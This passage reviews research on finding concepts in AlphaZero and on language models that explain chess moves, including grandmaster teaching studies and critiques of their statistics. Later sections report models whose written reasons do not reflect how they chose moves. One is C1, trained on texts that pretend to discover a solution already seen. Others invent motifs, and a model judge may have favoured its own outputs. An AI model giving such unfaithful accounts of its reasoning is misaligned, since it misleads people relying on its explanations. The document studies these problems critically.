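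The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between such lines may be arbitrary. If a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, they use only every second position.

In this invented example, the layer has three activations and the lines are two moves long.

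| | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 3) |
| After two moves | (2, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) works because it scores the chosen line higher than the alternative, 3 to 1 after one move and 2 to 1 after two, and it uses a single activation.

Unfortunately (0, 0, 0) also satisfies the inequalities. It gives every position a score of zero, zero is at least as high as zero, and no vector has a smaller sum. As printed, then, the problem always has the same solution, and that solution contains no information. The usual remedy is to require a gap, for example

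vᵀz_t⁺ ≥ vᵀz_{t,j}⁻ + 1

With this condition, (1, 0, 0) is the best answer in the example. But neither the published formulas nor the preprint's appendix, which names a standard solver, includes a gap or any other condition that excludes zero. The researchers went on to use vectors that were clearly not zero, so their code presumably did something the formulas leave out, which anyone repeating the study would have to guess.

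A gap alone wouldn't make the answer trustworthy. A vector in layer 19 has 16,384 adjustable numbers, so even a hundred inequalities would leave many possible vectors. Comparing the chosen line with several worse ones rules out some of them, but a vector can still fit the lines from one position and mean nothing in others. It could also agree with AlphaZero's preference without having helped produce it. Schut's team expected many useless candidates and used two filters to remove them.

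### Could a weaker network learn it?

The first filter is a teaching test with another network as the student. For each candidate vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions chosen to show a concept clearly. A position qualifies if, at every step, AlphaZero's chosen line scores at least as high on the vector as a worse line. They then randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

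The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It should understand chess but not the concept, so the researchers pick the latest version that agrees with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the positions. They measure agreement with

overlap = (1/N) Σ_i 1[argmax π_s(x_i) = argmax π_t(x_i)]

where π_s and π_t are the policies of the student and the teacher, N is the number of test positions, and the bracket counts 1 whenever both networks give the same move the highest probability. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

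loss = Σ_i KL(π_t(x_i), π_s(x_i))

over the training prototypes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses, so the student is learning to copy the teacher's move probabilities. If it then agrees with the teacher more often on the test prototypes, which it has never seen, the concept counts as teachable.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper reports that figure together with the 20% rule, so the stage may have removed many of them because no saved version did poorly enough on them to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

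The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. For the concepts the paper shows, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student the concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training did.

Students taught with prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students who had trained on random positions. This result is awkward because a lesson about one concept should help mainly with that concept. Perhaps the concepts are very broad, or the prototypes are just unusually instructive positions.

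The student in these results was a version of AlphaZero from training step 16,000. Kramnik thought that AlphaZero's understanding of material was still crude at that stage, so a grandmaster might already know a concept that was new to the student.

### Does it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games?

Schut's team tried to ensure novelty in two ways. First, before searching for concepts, they took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept only positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two policies preferred different moves. The stronger version would be expected to score only about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one, so AlphaZero learned whatever separates them when it was already very strong.

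Then they gave each remaining concept a novelty score. From the activations for human games they computed a set of basic directions u_1ʰ, u_2ʰ, and so on, and from those for AlphaZero's games a second set u_1ᵃ, u_2ᵃ, and so on. The score is

min_β ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} β_i u_iʰ‖ − min_γ ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} γ_i u_iᵃ‖

The first term is the part of the concept vector that remains unexplained after the best possible combination of k directions from human games. The second is the same for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. (The paper says these directions are the columns of a matrix U, but those have one entry per position instead of one per activation. They must be the columns of V, from the same calculation.)

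The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidate vectors would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

A positive score is weaker evidence of knowledge unique to machines than it seems. The candidate concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so we would expect many of them to fit those games better than human games. The score also depends on what people play, and grandmasters may understand some ideas that rarely appear in their games because their opponents avoid them.

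Looking at the concepts doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers argue that any description in words will make a new concept resemble old ones, because the words come from ideas people already have. They may be right, but then a description can't show whether a sceptic who says "this is just a prepared sacrifice" is correct. The remaining test is whether strong players can learn something from the concepts.

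### Four grandmasters, three phases

All four players ranked in the top 0.004% of those with international ratings. Schut's team wanted people at the limit of human knowledge, who might be able to learn a new concept with help but not quite alone. They borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called it the zone of proximal development.

The study turned prototypes into puzzles in which the player had to find AlphaZero's move. Each grandmaster had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

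1. The grandmaster solved the first set of puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines that AlphaZero's search had preferred.
3. The grandmaster solved a new set of puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. They did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. In each phase, the players also wrote a summary of their thoughts.

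The preprint reports the scores as percentages, and the published version gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth row has a small discrepancy in the number of puzzles. The preprint gives this player's second score as 44%, which is 7 of 16. The published table gives an improvement of 6 percentage points, which also fits 16 puzzles better than 15. With 16 puzzles, the total score after teaching is 24 of 52, or 46%.

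### A bishop takes the long way round

In one of the first-phase puzzles, White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5. Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it.

The position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black has advanced a pawn by one square. White seems to have wasted a move, but that pawn was part of the shelter for Black's king, which is about to castle behind it.

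The difference matters a few moves later. After an exchange in the centre, Black moves a knight to g4, which lets a black bishop capture White's queen. AlphaZero allows the capture. White takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count White has given up nine points for six, normally a bad trade. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7, according to the published paper.

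The grandmaster scored 0 out of 4 on this concept in the first phase and 2 out of 4 on new puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's lines. This is one of the paper's clearest examples of a person seeming to learn a concept, though the evidence is two more puzzles solved.

The researchers acknowledge that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but they consider AlphaZero's way of combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice new. A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, compares the line with the pawn on h6 and on h7, and objects that grandmasters may miss such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lack a concept. That seems a reasonable account of the first phase, since a player who saw that the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6 would hardly need a new concept to find the bishop move.

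Calculation explains the improvement less well, since nobody gets much better at calculating by studying a dozen solutions. But the grandmasters could learn which odd-looking moves are worth calculating. AlphaZero's policy network similarly directs the search towards a few candidate moves.

The answer to another puzzle for the same concept is a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later, AlphaZero pushes the pawn in front of White's king and lets Black's queen capture it with check. In return, White opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The printed line runs for 23 single moves before White is better. The grandmaster also missed this puzzle. After seeing the solution, he or she called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural".

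The researchers admit that what the two puzzles have in common is "perhaps not immediately clear". They suggest that the plans use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic or preventive goals, often by improving where the pieces stand, but that description would cover a large part of good chess. They also drew a graph linking the concept vector to vectors for familiar ideas, and found connections with gaining space and with recapturing pieces. The graph shows how the concept relates to known ones but doesn't show what is special about it.

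### How far 13 and 24 carry

The four players together solved 11 more puzzles after the teaching than before. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 3 to 39 percentage points if every answer were independent, but the answers come from only four people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Grandmaster 1 accounts for five of the 11 puzzles. If nobody had learned anything, the chance of all four improving would still have been one in 16, ignoring ties.

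Counting concepts instead of people gives a similar result. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Without the three ties, eight rises out of ten could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The published paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct (11/13 = 0.85), but the standard error is too small to be possible. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, so even if the eight gains and two losses were as close to the average as possible, the standard error would be 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the reported figures. It could still be significant, with p at about 0.02 in the most favourable case, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

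The researchers write that the results "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. The abstract of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* also describes the human study as preliminary. World champions are scarce, and these puzzles take a long time to solve.

### What else could have raised the scores

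Because the study had no comparison group, even a large and certain improvement would not show that the players had learned *these particular concepts*. In the first phase, a grandmaster sees an ordinary-looking position and may well play an ordinary good move. By the third phase, the same grandmaster has seen a dozen or more solutions that were strange quiet moves or sacrifices, and can start by looking for one. Doing so would raise the score on any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves, whatever the concept.

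Schut's team considers this possibility and replies that top players already search routinely for non-obvious ideas, so they should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but one of those players had just scored 0 out of 12. Knowing that the obvious move is usually wrong is valuable at any level, and a player can't learn that from the board.

A better reply would have been to use a control group, as the researchers did with networks. They trained some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students also improved on the concept test, though less than those trained on the concept. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then solved the same third-phase puzzles. Any advantage over that group would have been evidence that the concepts themselves helped. Four world-class players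 are probably too few to split, but the method would work equally well with forty strong amateurs, if they can grasp the concepts.

The puzzles before and after the teaching were also different. They were split at random, so neither set was harder by design. But each set had only four puzzles per concept, so one unusually easy puzzle could change the score for a concept by 25 percentage points. The researchers list puzzle difficulty and overthinking among the factors that may have affected the results.

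The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's. But they had selected positions in which two very strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and in some of these a grandmaster's choice may have been nearly as good. The filter on similar lines helps only partly, because the worse line from the search need not begin with the grandmaster's move. An engine could measure how much worse each answer was than AlphaZero's, but outsiders can't run this check because the researchers withhold the individual answers for privacy.

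The improvement may also have been short-lived. Schut's team measured unaided performance, which few studies of explanations do, but they did not retest the players later or check whether their games changed. They also didn't test trust, since every solution came from AlphaZero and was counted as correct.

### Lessons without a stated subject

Schut's team deliberately showed the grandmasters moves without explanations. Chess teachers often set a series of puzzles on one theme and let students find the common idea, which strong players are good at doing. Examples also avoid the errors that a generated description might contain, and they don't force an unfamiliar concept into familiar words. The lines come from AlphaZero's search, so they are faithful to its calculations, while a commentator's rationale may not be.

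The drawback is that nobody can tell what a player has learned. A player who solves a later puzzle might have grasped the concept or used a different idea that happens to suit the same position. It is just as hard to tell why a player fails.

The preprint by Schut and colleagues describes one concept that a grandmaster failed to apply in a later puzzle. In one position, AlphaZero's move was 33.g4, a pawn advance near the right-hand edge of the board from White's side. The answer to the later puzzle was 18.a4, a pawn advance on the left-hand edge, much earlier in the game. The two moves have little visible in common except that White advances a pawn on or near the edge, which doesn't explain why either move is good. If the concept vector captures something deeper, the player had to infer it from a handful of positions, mixed with puzzles on other concepts. Nobody could offer the player a sentence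 saying what to look for, which might have helped.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one said, even after seeing the solution, that it was hard to spot. The positions impressed these experts, but their comments don't show that they saw the unifying idea the vector is supposed to represent.

Schut's team suggests letting players question AlphaZero in future studies. A player could try a move AlphaZero rejected and see its reply, which AlphaZero's preferred line doesn't show. The researchers also suspect that a fixed time limit kept the grandmasters from learning more.

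The researchers offer two guesses about why AlphaZero finds moves that people miss. The first is that human players learn early which principles apply in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero was never taught these. It puts less weight on material than people do and switches more easily from one side of the board to the other. The second is that humans play against people, who get tired and run short of time, so they may reasonably prefer moves that are hard to answer over moves that are objectively best. If the first guess is right, much of the knowledge unique to AlphaZero would consist of familiar ideas in places where people have learned not to look for them. These would probably be easier to teach than a concept with no human name.

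### Later attempts

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other players. The part with human players would be fairly easy to repeat, since the researchers published all the puzzles they used. The search for concepts would be harder, because AlphaZero's code and games are not public.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the idea of contrasting good and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero and released the code. The method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite Leela's activations as a combination of features from a list of 2,048, with about 73 active at a time. Some of the features are meant to capture what the good and worse lines have in common, and the rest are meant to capture what distinguishes them.

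Some of the features looked meaningful. One seemed to respond to the safety of pieces and another to threats by a rook, though Poupart picked these examples by hand. Others responded only to a particular square or a single line of play. Poupart then tested whether a linear probe could use the features to tell good lines from worse ones. The probe's F1 score, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, was 0.566 with the features meant to distinguish the lines and 0.537 with the features meant to be common to both.

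This result is evidence against the idea that a few general concepts separate good plans from bad ones, but it doesn't refute Schut's team. They fitted separate vectors and threw away nearly all of them, while Poupart looked for one set of features that would work across 200,000 positions. Poupart's lines also came from Leela's network without a full tree search, so the "good" lines may not always have been much better than the bad ones. Poupart did not test the features with players.

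Press and Golubev's BinProp gives each motif a name and a one-sentence definition, so it provides the description in words that the grandmasters lacked. But it compares winning and losing positions without looking inside an engine, and most of the eight language models they tested came up with material advantage and the bishop pair, which club players already know. A few motifs are less standard, such as one where the opponent's pieces are stuck defending against passed pawns. BinProp doesn't require motifs to pass a novelty test like the one Schut's team used.

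It is also unknown how widely AlphaZero's concepts apply. Lomasov and colleagues point out that Schut's team studied only standard chess. A concept about the placement of pieces should also hold in Chess960, and the same method of puzzles and prototypes could test whether it does.

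## Language models that put an engine's judgement into words

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves with Schut and colleagues had no written explanation of what to look for. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can write one in seconds. But language models judge positions much less reliably than engines do, and what they write is just as fluent when it is wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into single claims and checked them using engine-based tools and experts' notes. When GPT-5.4 had no tools, 22.0% of its claims were wrong, and smaller open models got more than 40% wrong. Tools made the claims much more accurate, but the models still missed many of the ideas experts had pointed out.

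The obvious solution is to have an engine supply the judgement and a language model put it into words, but it is hard to decide what information the engine should pass to the language model.

### From forum comments to concepts

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues trace automatic chess commentary back to 2018, when Jhamtani and colleagues collected comments from an online chess forum and trained a neural network to write similar ones. In 2022, Lee and colleagues combined a language model with an engine that sorted moves into categories such as "excellent", "inaccuracy" and "blunder", which rate a move but don't explain why it is good or bad.

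Kim's team tried to supply the reason with concepts from inside an engine's network:

1. Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions for 21 concepts, such as White's king safety or Black's passed pawns. For each concept, the researchers kept the top and bottom 5% of positions.
2. They ran these positions through Leela Chess Zero and fitted a linear probe that separates the two groups. The direction that separates them is the concept vector v.
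3. To explain a move, they measured how much it changes each concept's score, vᵀz_after − vᵀz_before, where z is the network's activity. The concepts that change most come first.
4. They gave GPT-4o the move, the engine's evaluation, the leading concepts and a list of every attack on an enemy piece, and asked for a comment.

The probes were right 91% of the time on average, though only about 75% of the time for bishops and for White's queen. The researchers trained them on extreme cases, so the probes may do worse in ordinary positions, where a concept is neither strongly present nor clearly absent.

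Five club players with an average online rating of 1776 then judged comments on 50 moves. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comments | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Network from 2018 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with an engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
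| GPT-4o with an engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The 2018 network scores highest for correctness because its comments contain little that could be wrong. In one position it wrote "Black moves his queen to a safe square", while GPT-4o with concepts explained that the move supports a passed pawn on c3. Adding the engine's evaluation helped GPT-4o only slightly, and adding the concepts helped more.

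Illegal moves or nonexistent pieces appeared in 46% of GPT-4o's comments. Adding the engine reduced this to 28%, and adding concepts as well reduced it to 20%. Misjudged tactics also became less common. The list of attacks may account for some of the improvement in these simpler errors. Errors about long-term advantages stayed at 28%, although the concepts would be expected to help most there because they describe things like king safety, space and pawn structure.

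Press and Golubev later tried the method with Fable 5, a much stronger language model, on their test of whether the ideas in an explanation also hold in related positions. It averaged 0.051, little more than Fable 5 scored without the concepts and far below BinProp's 0.296. In one game, the concept-guided comment on a knight move was mostly that the knight was now in the centre. The test puts ordinary commentary at a disadvantage, because the prose has to be turned into short programs in a separate step before it can be scored. But giving a language model a list of familiar concepts evidently isn't enough for it to identify which of them decides the game.

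### Passing on the network's activity instead of text

Kim's concepts reach the language model as words. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that translating an engine's output into words loses too much. Their system, LLAMIA, passes Leela's internal activity directly to a language model with 14 billion parameters. Whenever the language model requests an assessment, a small connecting network turns this activity into 32 lists of numbers, in the form the language model uses for words. The language model can also try out a move and request an assessment of the new position.

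For comparison, the researchers trained a second version in the same way, but gave it only a text summary of Leela's top moves, their probabilities and their values. They call the difference in performance the "verbalization debt".

| Task | Text only | Text and internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human players' moves | 45% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
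| Ranking puzzles by how interesting players find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Game commentary, scored by a language model | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The advantage seems to come from Leela. When the researchers replaced eight of the 32 lists with lists from unrelated positions, the commentary score fell from 0.75 to 0.63.

Harini and colleagues conclude that words are a bottleneck, but their experiment compares LLAMIA with one rather short summary. A longer text, with more variations and the reasons for rejecting them, might have narrowed the gap. LLAMIA's commentary is also written in words, so if it helps readers, language can convey at least some of what the summary left out.

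There is some evidence that they help. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared comments from LLAMIA and the text-only version on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72.2% of 180 judgements and had no preference in 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA 4.2 for insight and the text-only version 2.5. The accuracy ratings were closer, at 4.3 and 3.2.

The players also estimated who was winning after reading a comment, and the researchers compared their estimates with Stockfish's evaluations.

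| Commentary | Correlation in complex positions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Text-only version | 0.28 |
| LLAMIA | 0.69 |

In simple positions the two versions were almost equal, with correlations of 0.82 for LLAMIA and 0.79 for the text-only version. LLAMIA's comments apparently contain usable information, but each level of difficulty had only five positions, so one unusual position could change the correlations a lot. Readers could also have copied a verdict such as "White is winning" from the comment, and the study didn't test whether they judged new positions better afterwards.

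### How Queen learns to explain

LLAMIA's tasks mostly concern single positions and moves people have played. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents Queen, which plays whole games and writes an analysis of each move. Each analysis compares several moves in prose, then gives the best move, a principal variation and an evaluation.

Queen joins a recent Leela network, which has 240 million parameters, to SmolLM3, a small language model with almost no training in chess. The connection is cross-attention, which lets the language model draw on Leela's activity for particular squares as it writes. In simplified form, each connecting layer updates the language model's activity d as

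d ← d + tanh(g) · softmax(QKᵀ/√m) V

Q comes from the text so far, K and V come from Leela's activity for the 64 squares, and m is the length of each row of Q. The softmax turns the matches between Q and K into weights that add up to 1, so a word about the knight on f6 can draw mainly on the activity for f6. The number g starts at zero, so the new layers have no effect at first, and their effect grows gradually during training. The 16 new layers connect early layers of Leela to early layers of SmolLM3 and later layers to later ones.

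At this point the language model still can't interpret what it receives. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained the connection on four kinds of question, in order of difficulty:

- What is on the board? For example, which pieces are on the g-file?
- What can the pieces do? Which of them can give check?
- What will be on the board after a given series of up to eight moves?
- What will the pieces be able to do then? After a pawn reaches e4, which pieces attack or defend d5?

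A program generated the questions and checked the answers. Leela and SmolLM3 stayed unchanged during this stage. By the end, the system correctly answered 96% of the hardest kind of question and about 99% or more of the others.

These lessons turned out to be essential. After its first training on written explanations, the full system avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. Without the question stage the figure was 1.3%, and with a written list of the pieces in place of Leela it was 9.7%. (A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.)

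The first explanations came from GPT-5.6-Sol. It analysed 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 analyses that recommended a legal move and avoided a mistake.

### Merging explanations of later positions

To improve on these first explanations, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted an old idea from planning, the Bellman update. In a two-player game, it sets the value of a position to

V(s) = max_a [−V(s_a)]

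where s_a is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because V(s_a) is the value for the opponent, who is then to move. Queen's training applies the same idea to explanations:

1. Queen analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers them all mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. Queen analyses each of the three resulting positions from scratch.
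3. If one of those analyses recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position, because Queen has more to learn there.
4. A second language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any chess ideas of its own.
5. The researchers keep the merged explanation only if its main line is better than Queen's original one at the first move where they differ, according to Stockfish.
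6. They train Queen on the explanations they have kept, usually about 250,000 per round.

Suppose three candidate moves lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent. The first move is then worth +2.25 to the player, so the merged explanation must present it as the best choice. The analyses of the other two moves show what goes wrong after them. Over several rounds, Queen learns to write explanations from the original position that previously required looking ahead.

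Queen's estimated Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with one dip. For comparison, the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. Each estimate comes from only 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points, so the dip may be due to chance, but the overall rise is far too large for chance to explain.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried starting Queen without GPT-5.6-Sol. They described changes in Stockfish's old hand-built factors with ready-made sentences, much as Das and Chernova had done, and used these descriptions as the first explanations. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 by its fourth stage, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage. Queen's playing strength therefore didn't depend on getting its first explanations from a leading language model.

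### Strong moves and weak concepts

The researchers compared Queen with two much larger general-purpose language models, both set to reason at length.

| Measure | Queen | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Elo | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| Puzzles, no mistake on the first move | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Puzzles, no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary positions, no mistake on the first move | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
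| Ordinary positions, no mistake in the whole line | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Soundness of the variations discussed (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Correct use of concepts (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Queen is clearly better at choosing moves but hardly better at showing what comes next. Its lead over Gemini for whole lines in puzzles is only two percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 puzzles. In ordinary positions, Queen's first move was acceptable 97% of the time, but in almost a third of cases the line meant to support it contained a later mistake. A student who plays through such a line may learn something false about a good move.

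Queen's low score for concepts, an average of 2.76, matters most for an explanation. On the scoring guide, a 3 means that the analysis is generally correct but has serious problems with invented motifs or patterns, and a 2 means that invented ones dominate. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model rated 1822, scored 2.94. Bhaskar and colleagues write in their conclusion that Queen's prose is about as coherent as that of leading language models, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

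In one analysis printed in the paper, for example, Queen recommends a reasonable queen move to c2 but also mentions a black knight on f8 that is "still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8. A beginner might not notice the error, and a test of the move alone would also miss it, because it doesn't affect the recommendation.

The training loop helps explain why such errors survive. Stockfish checks the moves in each round, but nothing checks whether a claimed fork exists. The second language model can't correct a false statement in the analyses it merges, because it has to stick to what they contain. If the merged explanation has a good main line, Queen trains on the false statement too. The researchers suggest that invented motifs may spread in this way.

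### Whose reasons are they?

If Queen just copied Leela's top move and invented an explanation for it, readers would learn little about how either program chose the move. To check for this, Bhaskar and colleagues selected 1,000 positions with at least five moves that were nearly as good as the best. Queen chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%.

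So Queen does more than copy Leela, but this also limits how its explanations can be used. In 53.8% of these positions, Queen was justifying a different move from the one the stronger network chose. Players can't rely on Queen to explain why Leela chose a move, and even when the two agree, they may have reached the move in different ways.

The disagreement also doesn't show that Queen's written reasons led to its choice. In the analysis with the misplaced knight, Queen names the queen move as best before it discusses the two alternatives. A language model writes from left to right, so the later comparison can't have influenced that first statement. One could test whether the rest of the analysis influences the final move by changing the text partway through and seeing whether the move changes too.

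The reasons a language model gives for a chess move can differ from the reasoning that found it, and the training of C1, a smaller chess model, shows this unusually clearly. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model Stockfish's solution to a puzzle and told it to write as if it were discovering the answer, without mentioning the engine or revealing that it had seen the solution. They trained C1 on about 40,000 of these accounts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for finding the right move.

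C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini-3-Flash, the model that wrote its training texts. In a smaller experiment, the pretence raised accuracy from 16.3% to 20.1%. But the training texts don't describe Stockfish's search or how Gemini-3-Flash got the answer, which it had from the start. C1 doesn't see the solution, so the text it writes may well help it find the move. However, reinforcement learning raised C1's accuracy on beginners' puzzles from 51% to 65% but lowered it on expert ones from 26% to 22%, and Tang's team suspects that the written reasoning doesn't capture the logic of the harder positions.

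C1 also shows how little puzzles can reveal about play. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, it lost all 32 of its games.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether explanations contain real reasons by deleting every mention of the move. If the remaining text describes what makes the move good, another model should be able to work out which move it was. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, wrote the explanations for endgame puzzles.

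| What the second model received | How often it named the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen |
|---|---|
| The position only | 4.7% |
| The position and the explanation, with the move removed | 7.3% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% |

Most of the useful information was the move itself. A third model showed a similar pattern. When GPT-4.1-mini did the guessing, it recovered its own moves 38–40% of the time, but it may have chosen the same move again without relying on the explanation. Mentioning a suitable theme did not guarantee quality. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned one came with the correct move 9% of the time, compared with 14% for those that didn't. Newer models would probably do better, and nobody appears to have run this test on Queen.

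Go has a similar problem. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model for Go whose training data includes 10 million positions annotated by KataGo and 100,000 human comments. According to *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), earlier work found that Go language models can recommend a suitable move but explain it inaccurately or misuse the game's terms.

### Language models as judges

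Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol score the prose in their comparison. The same model had written Queen's first explanations and was one of Queen's competitors. It gave its own analyses the highest marks for concepts and fluency, and may have favoured its own style. The researchers also told the judge that some analyses contain special markers for pieces and squares, which would make Queen's easy to recognise.

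The judge received Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the main line to help it assess the variations, but it had no similar help in deciding whether a knight was on a strong square or a pawn was weak. Queen's score of 2.76 is therefore one language model's opinion, though the knight on f8 suggests the criticism has some basis.

Kim and colleagues directly compared a language-model judge with people. Their judge, which also received an engine's assessment, rated comments for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Its scores correlated with those of the five players at 0.40 to 0.56. Older measures, which count the words a comment shares with a human one, had correlations that were near zero or negative.

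But the judge's average scores differed worryingly from the players'. The players found GPT-4o's comments (0.49) about as relevant as the forum users' (0.52), while the judge gave GPT-4o 0.79 and the forum users 0.51. GPT-4o's comments were longer and more polished, but they were also wrong much more often. The judge's four scores did not include correctness.

Human judgements are also an imperfect standard, because the five players agreed moderately about correctness (0.54, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about everything else (0.18 to 0.24).

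A judge is even less independent when the system it evaluates was trained on its scores. GPT-4o's scores were part of the reward for LLAMIA's commentary, and the 0.75 in the results is also a score of this kind. The human players' preference is better evidence for LLAMIA, even though there were only 12 players.

Hebbar and colleagues find that ordinary language-model judges can't reliably detect factual errors in chess commentary, so they check one claim at a time, such as "the knight attacks the queen", which a program can easily verify. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) prepares similar checks for Go by pairing reviews that strong players wrote for weaker ones with KataGo's estimates of the score, the winning chances and who will own each point on the board. Such checks can catch a comment that puts a knight on the wrong square, but they can't determine whether the comment covers what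 the student most needed to hear.

### Tutors and their students

Which point a comment should make depends on the student. A grandmaster may want to know why a quiet move beats another quiet move, while a beginner may need to hear that a bishop is under attack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their comments only on experienced players, although commentary is often for beginners.

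*StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to tutoring. A language model receives the student's move, the engine's best move and the likely continuation after each. It then writes a message that corrects the mistake, compares the moves, explains the long-term plan or asks a leading question. The messages help train programs that imitate students. Such a program could make it easier to try out a tutor, but only if it learns from advice as a person would. Testing that requires real students.

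*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) had learners practise forks and pins with recommended moves, then tested them. Some learners got no explanation, some got a "placebic" one, which looks like an explanation but has no useful content, and some got one they could act on. The placebo is a useful control because fluent text might make people feel helped or pay more attention even if it teaches them nothing. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, but the experiment would also suit explanations written by a language model.

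A brief literature search found no study that tested whether people play chess or Go better on their own after lessons from a language model. The closest evidence is Das and Chernova's endgame study, which used ready-made sentences as explanations. In a step towards such a test, Cui and colleagues judge a description by how well a player plays after reading it.

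## Describing a plan in words and testing whether a player can follow it

A chess player who gets a good move from an engine will need another after the opponent replies, and the reply may not be the one the engine predicted. A description of a plan can't cover every position that could come up, but to be useful it should at least cover the opponent's likely replies. For example, "Sacrifice the queen, then win it back with a knight fork" doesn't help a player whose opponent declines the queen.

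Cui and colleagues try to put such plans into words, a task they call chess strategy verbalization. They test a description by giving it to a player and measuring how well the player does with it, whereas researchers usually judge chess commentary by its prose. Admoni and colleagues' comparison of written summaries with video clips suggests that readers' preferences would be a poor substitute for this test.

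### From a tree of moves to a paragraph

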